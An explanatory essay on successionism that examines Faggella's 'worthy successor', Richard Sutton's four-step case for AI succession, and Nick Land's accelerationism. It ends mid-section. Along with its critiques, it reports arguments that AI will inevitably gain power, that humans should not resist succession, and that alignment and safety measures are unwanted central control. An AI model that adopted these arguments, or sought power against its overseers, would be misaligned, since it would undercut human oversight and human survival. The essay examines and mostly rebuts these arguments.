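# Successionism and the charge that accelerationists abandoned humanism

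## What successionism is and how the quarrel over humanism began

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even desirable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. Replacement may mean that AI systems take over the decisions that shape the future while people live on, or that no people remain. The view is most common among technologists. Many of its critics come from the same circles and like technology just as much, so each side accuses the other of abandoning an older optimism about machines.

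In September 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosted a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor", his term for an AI so valuable that humanity should be willing to hand the future to it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the guests that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella called him a brave man, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), since most people in that room, and probably in no other room in the country, would disagree with him. Faggella asked his audience to think of consciousness as a flame, of humanity as the torch that now carries it, and of AI as a torch that might carry it much farther. On that view, a future without humans could be good as long as consciousness continued.

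### The name and its two senses

The term "successionism" comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who also runs a health-care AI company. He used it fairly narrowly, to mean foreseeing that machines will cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that, even without wishing for it. He wanted a word for this attitude because he feared that once AI could do all human work, firms might automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needed people as workers or customers, and that a minority of humans might be content to let this happen. He argued that better techniques for making AI obey would not help, because an obedient system would also obey an owner who does not care whether humanity survives.

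In 2026 the writer L Rudolf L distinguished two kinds of successionism. *Control successionism* is the view that AI, not humans, should steer the future, whether or not humans survive. In its mild form, incorruptible AI systems take over some of the work of bureaucracies, which Rudolf does not object to. In its strong form, humans should give up choosing and judging altogether, even about their own lives. An example would be a world where everyone is alive and comfortable under a benevolent AI whose decisions nobody can overturn. Critch's definition would not cover that world, since nobody dies in it. *Experiential successionism*, of which Faggella's flame is an example, is the view that a world with AI minds and no humans could be as good as a human world, or better.

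A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might trust an AI to govern and still think that government exists only for the sake of human lives. Others might want people to stay in charge even though they value digital minds as highly as human ones. Some people fit neither sense. Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he would not mind if humans died out, because AI systems had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them. His reasoning does not depend on AI being wise or conscious.

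The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, dislikes the word for another reason. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that it draws attention to AI that displaces us "like an invasive species" and away from people who want to turn themselves into posthumans, beings so enhanced that they no longer count as human. Some of these people believe ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans, which Torres calls the coexistence view; others hold the replacement view. Torres thinks coexistence would not last, since posthumans would have no reason to keep a useless species that uses up resources. That forecast may be right, but people who hope for coexistence and turn out to be wrong have not wished for anyone's extinction.

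### Four claims that people run together

The same confusion of forecasts with wishes runs through much of the debate. It helps to keep four claims apart:

1. AI will replace us.
2. We cannot stop it.
3. It would not be bad.
4. We should help it along.

People can expect AI to replace humanity and still be horrified or saddened by the prospect. Critch is horrified by it. He thinks extinction is more likely than survival, and he works to prevent it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who said that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could no longer be stopped, and that he saw no future for humanity other than permanent rule by it. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. He is helping to build superintelligence even though he would rather avoid this outcome, so we can't reliably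 infer what people want from what they build.

Someone can also judge that replacement would not be bad without predicting or advocating it. A philosopher might think a world of happy digital minds would be as good as ours but expect that it will never exist, or hold that nobody should risk replacement while we cannot tell whether machines feel anything. Anyone who says we should help bring it about must also assume that we could tell a good successor from a bad one, and that the wishes of people now alive do not settle the matter.

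Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, offers a psychological explanation for why the claims so often appear together. Thinking about AI progress and its dangers is painful, and a story that presents replacement as "desirable, heroic, or inevitable" takes the pain away. The combination is logically odd, since an inevitable event would happen without heroes. But it makes sense as comfort, because people who expect to live with an outcome have a motive to find it good.

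### What each view wants to survive

Four related terms cause as much confusion as the four claims, and they are easiest to tell apart by what supporters of each view want to survive.

Humanism in this dispute is the view that technology exists to serve human beings and their flourishing. It can be secular or religious; Vox quotes Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on the "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Humanists differ over how far technology may alter us. In a separate interview with Vox, a defender of humanism grants that the tradition was "inappropriately exceptionalist" when it denied feelings or moral standing to other living things. The interviewee warns that people who have corrected that error can easily go further and treat any attachment to humans as an error of the same sort.

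Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend and improve themselves while something of them continues. Transhumanists are willing to give up the body if the person survives. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks the reader to imagine a 170th birthday on which "you feel stronger than ever", which assumes that the same person is still there. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reasoned in a similar way in a 2017 blog post that Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes. He guessed that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with the machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Altman wanted the merger, but Truthdig counts that as human extinction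 too. The disagreement depends largely on whether an upload, a mind copied into software, is still the same person.

Posthumanism has other meanings in universities, but in this quarrel it is the view that beings who are no longer human may rightly follow us, provided they are our descendants. The essay *why i am not a successionist* uses two stories about chimpanzees to show how this differs from successionism. In the first, chimpanzees gradually evolve into something like us. In the second, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. No chimpanzees remain in either story, but the essay treats the first kind of change as acceptable for humanity and rejects the second, however good the successors are.

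Anti-humanism rejects the human being as the source or measure of value and as the agent of history, but it does not specify what, if anything, ought to survive. The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* begins with a line from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote in 1966 that "Man is an invention of recent date", and one perhaps nearing its end. Foucault meant the modern concept of man, which could end without anybody dying. The critic Adam Kirsch later grouped transhumanists with radical environmentalists in his book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, and The New Atlantis' review of it, *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, calls the people in it "extinction advocates". Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, objects to a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism. Their views on survival support his objection, since transhumanists want people to live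 far longer, while antihumanists would be content with a planet that had no people.

### Hans Moravec's children

The picture of AI as humanity's offspring is much older than the word successionism. Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec argued that people inherit both genes and culture, the growing stock of information in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on human bodies, but machines do more to maintain it every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Humanity will then have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", though Moravec denied that this meant oblivion.

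Moravec gave several answers about what would become of people, and they are not very consistent. One was a pension for everyone. In the early 1990s he told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that governments could lower the retirement age step by step until it reached birth, and pay for it by taxing industries that robots ran. He called for redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes", and for international rules to make robot companies pay the countries they settled in. These proposals depend on people keeping the power to tax. But in *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec expected robots to become indispensable and to "develop a volition and purposes of their own", which makes the tax revenue less certain.

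Another answer was to leave the body. In *Mind Children*, Moravec describes a robot surgeon that works down through the brain of a conscious patient, writing a program to simulate each layer of tissue. The patient can press a button to compare the simulation with the original. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) complained that Moravec took for granted the point in dispute, whether machines can duplicate everything in a human mind. Leithauser also pointed out that the operation would make each individual immortal, and that mankind, as a species that expects to live about seventy years, would therefore vanish.

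Moravec went further in his next book, excerpted alongside Blair's interview. It describes a growing region of pure computation that consumes the old universe and keeps whatever it meets as a simulation, which may live on "as if nothing had happened". Moravec thus combined a transhumanist hope for individual people with a successionist forecast for the species. Later writers have tended to take up either the hope or the forecast.

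### The two charges

The present quarrel is between accelerationists and AI safety advocates. Accelerationists believe technological and economic change should go faster, though they disagree about its purpose. The best-known group is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon and others began in 2022. AI safety advocates believe advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity, and they want to prevent that.

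Accelerationists accuse safety advocates of betrayal. They say these advocates used to be techno-optimists, who believed that technology had on the whole made life better and would continue to, but lost their nerve when the most powerful technology came within reach. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes an encyclopedia entry that describes e/acc as often treating opposition as "Luddite regression", but that is an outsider's summary, not an accelerationist's own words.

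Safety advocates counter that techno-optimism was always optimism on behalf of human beings, and that anyone who would accept a future without them has given up its purpose and kept only the technology. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) makes an early, similar argument, linking replacement by AI to "the end of humanism as we know it" and saying that "extinctionist accelerationists seem insane".

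### What the evidence can show

Both charges are about what people believe, and the evidence of what they believe varies considerably in strength, sometimes within a single article. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton answers the reporter's questions. Google's co-founder Larry Page appears in the same essay only through a conversation recounted in the book *Life 3.0*. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier reports what he has heard unnamed researchers say at dinners and parties.

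A person's own words are the best evidence of what they believe, but they need context. In 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time, said that the question had many others implicit in it, and answered "Yes" when Douthat asked whether the human race should survive. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) opens with the hesitation. It is striking, but a pause can have many causes, and Thiel did answer yes. Short posts are even harder to interpret. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to want humanity replaced. In the post, Musk did not say what should happen to humanity afterwards.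 Altman had used the same bootloader image in 2017 for the outcome he hoped to avoid.

A secondhand account of what someone said shows what the witness remembers, or says he remembers. Wording and tone get lost, and a witness with a stake in the quarrel may make the remark sound harsher than it was. Confirmation from a second witness or from the speaker makes the account much more reliable.

Only surveys can estimate how common a belief is, and their results depend on who replied and how the question was worded. Field reports can show that people hold a view and how they reason about it. Vox's reporter met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium. Their attendance does not prove that they agreed with him, since Carson attended too. Because the invitation allowed the reporter to name only the keynote speakers, readers can't identify the cheerful researcher on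 the balcony and ask him what he meant.

A belief may commit someone to more than they accept, and critics can show this by argument. Someone may believe, for example, that a mind's substrate, the material it runs on, doesn't affect its worth. A critic may infer that letting humans die out would be harmless if enough digital minds replaced them. But most people think that one human being is worth as much as another, and they don't conclude that replacing one with another would be harmless.

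## Richard Sutton's recorded case for succession to AI

Richard Sutton has defended succession to AI in talks and interviews since at least 2015. He is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program discovers by trial which actions bring the most reward, without being told what to do. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing science, with his collaborator Andrew Barto (MacPherson, 2025, *AI's architect*).

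His research shapes his idea of a successor. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that AI systems that learn for themselves with more computing power keep outperforming those that rely on human knowledge. He thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the wrong starting point because they learn to mimic what people say rather than to predict the results of their own actions. The Tech (2026) reports that in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026, he described his quest for an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from experience. Such a successor would owe very little to human writing, so it would not fulfill the hope of the researcher at Faggella's symposium who expected the human spirit to live on in AI because AI had learned from human text.

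### What he said between 2015 and 2026

Sutton's earliest and bleakest statement comes from a 2015 talk, which Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* quotes. He asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He raised extinction as a worst case, not a goal, though his question invites the answer that even the worst case would be bearable.

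In 2023 Sutton made the case for succession at a conference in Toronto and again in Shanghai. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarizes the Toronto session. Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He suggested that some of these systems, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools. He also said that people should not resist the rise of AI, and should celebrate its achievements as extensions of their own civilization. In Shanghai that July he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Jacobin quotes both phrases without the surrounding sentences. He also told the magazine's reporter that biological extinction was "not the point", since human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". This is the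 same idea as Faggella's flame, and it is Sutton's clearest statement of experiential successionism on the record.

Faggella interviewed Sutton in August 2024 for a podcast series on worthy successors. The episode, The Trajectory's *Richard Sutton* (2024), is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", an idea he returned to a year later.

After the Turing Award, Sutton talked more about politics. In 2025 he gave his first large public talk since the prize, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Sutton, 2025), at Upper Bound, an AI conference in Edmonton. He told the audience to meet AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that in Singapore in June, he predicted that superintelligent AI would be an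 "unalloyed good" for the world. At a conference in Shanghai in September, he said that certain organizations and people had stoked fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

That same month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Richard Sutton*, the most important interview for this section, with a transcript. In it, Sutton explains his reasoning step by step as Patel pushes back. In February 2026 Sutton spoke at the University of California, Los Angeles. His abstract for the talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), repeats the call for courage, pride and adventure almost word for word.

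### The four steps

Sutton told Patel that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, and gave four reasons:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
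4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He called these "clear and sure to happen". Patel accepted all four and the conclusion, so Sutton never had to defend them in the interview.

No world authority exists today, but Sutton's argument requires that none emerge before superintelligence is built, and he gave no reason to expect that. People can also forbid one dangerous thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Rival states signed a convention against biological weapons in 1972, although the Soviet Union then secretly violated it for years, so the precedent gives both sides some support. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shares Sutton's wish to steer toward good futures but sees no reason to accept that humans will always fail to coordinate. Sutton's own panel in Toronto came close to the same view.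 Rifat lists among its points of agreement that history is full of unforeseen downturns, and that culture and individual decisions can therefore matter.

In Singapore, Sutton urged his audience to "resist the calls for centralised control". Nobody would need to resist those calls if no authority could ever decide what happens to AI. He could answer that an attempt at control might do great harm and still fail. But that would be a forecast about how well control works, and it would need more support than the absence of a world government.

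The claim that researchers will understand intelligence is hard to refute, because Sutton set no deadline. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is a natural process will struggle to explain why researchers would never understand it, given enough time. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports his view that AI still can't make the most of experience because it lacks the ability to learn continually and to learn how to learn. He has put the chance of something resembling human-level general AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, and told his Singapore audience that superintelligent agents would take several decades. Succession may not require understanding intelligence, since engineers often build things that work before they know why.

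Progress is also unlikely to stop at human level. Earlier in the interview Patel brought up AlphaGo, a program that could beat any human at the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton added that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by using no human knowledge. The example shows that human ability was not the limit in Go, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it proves little about governing a country or running a company. The weak point is the word "won't", because researchers could stop if someone made them. Sutton assumes that no authority is strong enough to do that, so anyone who doubts his view of coordination has reason to doubt this step too.

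The claim about power depends a good deal on what intelligence means. Sutton likes computer scientist John McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". On that definition, a more intelligent agent will tend to achieve more of its goals, and resources help with almost any goal. But the ability to achieve goals also depends on legal rights, weapons, allies and a head start. The people who control nuclear weapons, for example, are not the most intelligent people alive. Sutton could reply that differences in intelligence among humans are tiny compared with the difference between humans and other animals, which did give one species control of most of the planet. That is a better precedent for his claim, though it is a single case.

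A commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the goals in McCarthy's definition need not be the agent's own. An intelligent AI that pursued its owner's goals could make the owner powerful and hold no power itself. Sutton said in Toronto that he objects morally to keeping AI as a servant, but his objection does not show that people will be unable to do so.

Together, the four steps make a reasonable case that succession is likely if research continues and nobody coordinates to prevent it, but "inevitable" is too strong. If each step had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66 percent.

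### What the argument leaves open

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is "AI or augmented humans". If the most intelligent beings turn out to be people who have extended their own minds, people of a sort will still be in charge, much as transhumanists hope. Sutton did not predict which of the two it would be. In Toronto he also said that people would inevitably augment themselves through technology, so including "augmented humans" was not a concession to Patel.

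Extinction does not follow either. The argument is about who gains resources and power, and most people have always lived without much of them. In the Toronto discussion, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, said that the historical record holds "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. He is right if he meant deliberate campaigns, but humans have wiped out many species by hunting them or taking over their land, usually without intending to. Sutton himself mentioned the Neanderthals, who are extinct, to Patel as a possible comparison for us. If we lost power, our survival would depend on others.

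Sutton was explicit that his argument does not imply approval of succession. Among the possible successions, he said, "there could be good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes". He was trying to be realistic about where we are and then to ask "how we should feel about it". People in this debate conflate four claims: that AI will take over, that we can't stop it, that this would not be bad, and that we should help it along. The steps of Sutton's argument support only the first two, and he needs other arguments for the last two.

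Critics do not always distinguish between these. In a call for papers, Torres defines "pro-extinctionism" as the view that AI or some other posthuman ought to replace our species in the coming decades, and says that Sutton has endorsed this "or something similar". None of Sutton's four steps concerns what ought to happen. His remark about meat humans gives Torres better grounds, because in it he treats the loss of the species as beside the point. But someone can think a loss would not matter much without wanting it. "Something similar" fairly describes Sutton's remarks to Jacobin, though the definition goes further than anything he is on record as saying.

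### From replication to design

Sutton's first reason for welcoming succession to AI is a humanist one. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, and that intelligence is an essential part of being human. In his view, finding out how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities.

He then set that reason aside as "human-centric" and took what he called the point of view of the universe. Humans, animals and plants are replicators. A replicator can make copies of itself without understanding how it works, as parents do when they have children whose intelligence nobody can explain. Buildings and machines are designed, so their makers understand them and can change them in other ways and at other speeds. Until now, designed things have not been able to design anything, but Sutton thinks people are making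 ones that can, in the form of AI. Eventually, AI systems may build other AI systems and stop replicating altogether. He counts this as one of "the four great stages of the universe". First there was dust, which formed stars. The stars made planets, the planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. At Upper Bound he said that creating intelligent machines that design new things is part of humanity's role in the universe.

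The distinction is useful, but the AI Sutton wants to build fits it badly. He says we will understand designed intelligence, but he also wants an agent that starts with as little built-in knowledge as possible and learns everything else from experience. Its designers would understand how it learns, but that would not be enough to understand what it had come to know and want after years of learning, just as a biologist who knew exactly how brains learn would not know what a particular child will believe at thirty. When Patel spoke of "entities we don't fully understand", Sutton did not answer that we would understand them.

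Minutes earlier, Sutton had said that designed minds might understand each other, and even themselves, badly. He imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn about distant places or new subjects, then takes their knowledge back into its own mind. He warned that the returning copies could bring viruses or "hidden goals", and that the AI could lose its mind this way. This sounds a lot like the age of replication, because the machines copy themselves and cannot be sure what is inside the copies.

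His third reason is that we can see AI as family. He said that whether AI belongs to humanity is "our choice". We can regard these systems as our offspring and take pride in what they achieve, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. Hans Moravec also described AI as offspring in the 1980s, but Sutton was less sure of the comparison. He wondered aloud how something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. If it is a choice, he can recommend seeing AI as offspring, but he can't use that view to prove that people who feel no kinship with AI are mistaken.

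Sutton's last argument is that humanity has a poor record. He calls the present state of the world "pretty bad" and thinks humanity is far from perfect, though it may be the best thing there has been. This makes him open to change. But a poor record by itself is only a reason to want something better, and nobody knows yet what record the successors would have.

### Control, fear and cooperation

Sutton's politics follow from a comparison between AI systems and people. At Upper Bound he listed centralized ways that people try to control others, including limits on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. He compared these with proposals for AI, including letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power, aligning AI to people's goals, and "safety" in general. BetaKit reports that he found the arguments for both kinds of control "eerily similar" and thought that fear drives both. He wants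 decentralized cooperation instead, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he admitted that humans often "suck" at this.

In Singapore he said he fears that central authorities might take too much power and become authoritarian, or might simply slow everything down. He thinks either would damage cooperation, which he called "the source of all that is good in the world". He also thinks that the dangers of AI come from people, and that we should change the world in which AI systems operate rather than the systems themselves. He said that someone who grows up where cooperation brings no benefit will not cooperate, and he wants a world in which cooperation comes naturally to AI. In 2023 he co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, which gives away all its research so that no country can control it.

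Even people who fear AI far more than Sutton does have reason to agree with part of this. An agency that could decide who may build AI would have a great deal of power over everyone else, and governments have often used safety as an excuse. Critch has a related worry about the owners of obedient AI. But fear is not evidence that a danger is unreal. People who fear a flood may exaggerate it and still be right to build a dam. Sutton's remark that some organizations benefit from the fear of AI doesn't show that the danger is unreal either, since others benefit from the lack of fear. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who also have Turing Awards, warn about the dangers of unregulated AI. Sutton told BetaKit that he was "disappointed" with researchers who help to demonize the field. He was objecting to the effect of their warnings, which doesn't settle whether the warnings are true.

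Sutton does see some dangers. He worries that people will believe whatever they read from a language model, although its output is sometimes wrong. That worry is about gullible users rather than a powerful agent with its own goals.

The greatest difficulty is that his politics are hard to reconcile with the last of his four steps. People with different goals cooperate partly because they need one another and can punish cheats. If AI systems gain most of the resources and power, humans may have little to offer them and no way to enforce a bargain. Whether cooperation is still rational for the AI would then depend on what it values. Sutton might hope that many AI systems will keep each other in check, or that early habits of cooperation will last after power has shifted. Agüera y Arcas complained in Toronto that people too often think of intelligence in terms of dominance, and Sutton agreed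 that his aim was to avoid dominance. He has not explained how that aim fits with his forecast that power will go to the most intelligent.

### Patel's three objections

Patel first objected to the comparison with offspring, arguing that kinship alone is no reason for comfort. Nazis were human too, he said, and if we learned that the next generation would be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing power to them. Sutton answered that most of humanity has little influence on what happens anyway, and no say over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. Even as a citizen, he said, he often feels that nation states are out of control.

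This is the idea behind the subtitle of Faggella's episode, and it is true but incomplete. It may lessen the sense of loss, because people can't lose control they never had. But someone with no influence over the government still has good reason to care whether Nazis run it. Human rulers have also needed other humans as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, which gives even powerless people some protection. That protection could disappear if rulers had machines to fill all of those roles.

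Sutton added that much depends on how people feel about change, and that those who think the world is in a bad state will be more open to it. Patel replied, using the example of the Bolshevik Revolution, that a Russian in the 1900s could have thought the tsar was governing badly and the country needed change, and still have wanted to know what kind of change before supporting it. Patel wanted to understand where AI is going and, as far as possible, make the change good for humans.

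Sutton conceded that we should be concerned about the future and that "we should try to make it good". But he said we should also know our limits and not feel entitled because we were here first. He asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have over the future. He thought it better to work on our families and our own goals, over which we have far more control. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go a particular way, and said that people who insist on different futures will end up in conflict. These arguments for modesty about grand plans apply just as much to the people trying to build superintelligence, since hardly anything else a few thousand people could do would push the whole future so firmly in one direction.

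Patel's third objection compared AI to children. Good parents, he said, try to give their children good values in case they ever hold power, without deciding that their son will be president and their daughter will run Intel. He thought we could treat AI similarly. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel did not think so, but said that parents manage to teach honesty and the habit of refusing to do harm even though they have not settled what true morality is.

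Sutton accepted most of this. He restated it as teaching general principles that make good developments more likely, and called it "all good". He also warned that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. At Upper Bound, however, he had listed aligning AI to people's goals among the demands for central control. A laboratory can train an AI to be honest without a central authority, just as parents can teach a child to be honest without one. So some of what Sutton opposes as safety looks a lot like the education that Patel described and Sutton approved of.

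### Voluntary change and succession without resistance

In the same answer, Sutton added that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and he called this a very important point. It is not obvious how this fits with his 2023 advice not to resist succession.

Sutton could consistently urge people to accept succession and still insist on their consent, as a doctor can when recommending an operation. But consent has value only if people can also refuse, and he says that succession is inevitable. His first step makes the problem worse, because if nobody can refuse on humanity's behalf, nobody can agree on its behalf either. Many people together might refuse through practical measures such as a pause or a limit on computing power, but he rejects these as centralized control.

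He may have meant that no individual should have to augment their brain or work with AI, and that people who preferred an unaugmented life could keep it. A world that honored that choice would be much better than one that did not. But a person who turns down augmentation will still live in a world where augmented people and AI systems hold the power, so the most important change will affect that person without their consent. Sutton's condition is coherent as a rule for how people should be treated during succession, but it can't be a condition on whether succession happens unless he gives up either his claim that succession is inevitable or his opposition to collective limits.

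### Whether he softened

Sutton's wording changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 he said that AI could displace us from existence and that we should not resist. Speaking with Patel in 2025, he acknowledged that the outcome could be bad, said that we should try to make the future good, approved of teaching AI sound principles and asked for change to be voluntary. Mowshowitz, who has little sympathy for successionism, got the impression that Sutton wants people to choose carefully among futures.

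Some of the contrast comes from differences between the sources. The harshest phrases from 2023 are fragments in an article about extinction risk, and "could displace us" on its own can be read as a warning as much as a welcome. Rifat's fuller account of the Toronto session, from the same year, already includes augmented humans and peaceful coexistence between people and AI with different goals. Patel also asked questions that a lecture audience seldom can, and Sutton's mildest statements were answers to them.

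His later statements do not form a steady trend either. In Singapore, he predicted an "unalloyed good" three months before he told Patel that some outcomes could be bad. He does not seem to have withdrawn the remark about meat humans. He was more careful with Patel about the means of succession than he had been before, but his view of its direction did not change. In his abstract for the Los Angeles talk, five months after the interview, he again calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and asks people to embrace it. The abstract includes a sentence against centralized control but none about consent.

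## Nick Land's texts against humanism

The British philosopher Nick Land has argued since the early 1990s that markets are already building humanity's successors. Richard Sutton, who expects researchers to build them, hopes that people will be proud of them, but Land gives people no reason for pride. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* opens with that line and adds that Land's vision seemed like "fringe raving" until technology billionaires and far-right thinkers took it up.

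Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick at the time. The line comes from "Meltdown", a talk he gave there at ten one morning to an audience worn out by the previous night's rave, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). At a conference two years later he lay on the floor and recited cut-up poetry. The cultural theorist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed philosophy with science fiction, dance music and the occult, and Land later led it. He resigned from Warwick in 1998.

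Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier collected Land's essays in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). In their introduction, they admire his "virulent anti-humanism" and call the pieces "increasingly delirious theory-fictions". It is often hard to tell argument from performance in these pieces. Land's blog posts and essays of the 2010s are plainer, so they are a better guide to what he claims.

### The loop and its temporary host

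Land's theory of capitalism depends on the difference between negative and positive feedback. Negative feedback corrects a system that strays from its usual state, as when a thermostat turns the heating off because a room is too warm. Positive feedback amplifies any change, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and a faint hum grows into a howl. If a change is multiplied by *k* each time it goes round the loop, after *n* rounds it is *k*ⁿ times its original size. After fifty rounds, a change is about 117 times as large if *k* is 1.1, but only about half of one percent of it remains if *k* is 0.9.

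Land argued in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) that modern capitalism is a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". A firm that buys a better machine earns more and can spend the profit on an even better one, and its competitors have to follow. As machines do more of the work, the process depends less on anything outside itself. Land calls it "inherently nihilistic" because it has no purpose except its own growth, and he describes mankind as "its temporary host, not its master".

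He had made the same claim in stranger terms in "Machinic Desire" (1993), where he described capitalism's past as "an invasion from the future". The invader is an artificial intelligence that has to put itself together using only its enemy's resources. The enemy is humanity, and the resources are whatever people supply, such as labor, money, scientific curiosity and the wish for a faster computer. On Land's account, people who build AI are material the invader uses to build itself, even if they think they are serving their own ends.

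Taken literally, the claim is hard to defend, since a machine that does not exist yet cannot arrange its own construction. It makes more sense as the milder claim that markets may be moving toward machine intelligence without aiming at it, because each step is profitable. Evolution produced the eye in the same way, because each small improvement in sight was useful at once. Someone who looked back from the end would see what seemed to be a plan. Land appears to mean more than this, since on his blog he questioned the rule that earlier events must explain later ones, but his argument about capitalism works just as well if the future cannot cause the past.

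He also described the process as a reversal of means and ends. People make tools to meet their needs, but the tools require energy, repairs and money, and people's lives come to be organized around providing them. In a 2014 essay titled "Teleoplexy", he used that word for purpose that has turned back on itself in this way. He wrote there that "Acceleration is techonomic time", a phrase that treats technology and the economy as one process. Non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* explains "techonomic time" as a capitalist system that models itself in digital machines.

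### Why humanism counts as a brake

In this theory, human needs act as the thermostat's setting. When an industry injures its workers or empties a town, people pass laws, form unions or vote for pensions, and these measures pull the process back toward something people can live with. In an essay from the 1990s that appeared in Greek in 2021, Plant and Land accuse Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, of spreading propaganda against positive feedback and so creating a science of stability that shuts out the future. They call the arrangements that protect us from runaway change the "Human Security System".

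Land borrowed much of his vocabulary from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who used "deterritorialization" for the way markets pull people and things loose from family, nation and custom. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism also replaces the old restraints with new ones, whereas Land blames the restraints on politics. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes Land's call in "Machinic Desire" for "ever more uninhibited marketization", along with his remark that "Only proto-capitalism has ever been critiqued", by which Land meant that nobody has yet seen capitalism without restraints.

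Land's theory can show that human needs slow the loop down, but this is a fault only if the loop's growth matters more than the people it affects, which humanists deny. A thermostat likewise limits a furnace, and that keeps the furnace useful to the people in the house.

The theory is somewhat persuasive as a description, since firms do automate under pressure from competitors and spend the proceeds on more automation. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a Lithuanian study of Land's idea of capital, grants that he follows real and important tendencies. But it finds contradictions in his account, questions whether capital can break away from human beings, and contrasts his vision of a technological singularity with the threat of climate crisis. Positive feedback also lasts only as long as its energy supply, and it can reach a limit before then, as a microphone's howl does when the amplifier is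 at full power.

People also still own the firms, buy most of what they sell and enforce the contracts. For humanity to be a temporary host, machines would have to take over all of these roles. Andrew Critch fears much the same process and works to prevent it.

### Can a mind keep an arbitrary goal?

The loop might explain how machines become intelligent, but not what goals they will have. A market could in principle produce a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, but Land argued in a series of blog posts from the 2010s that this devotion would not last.

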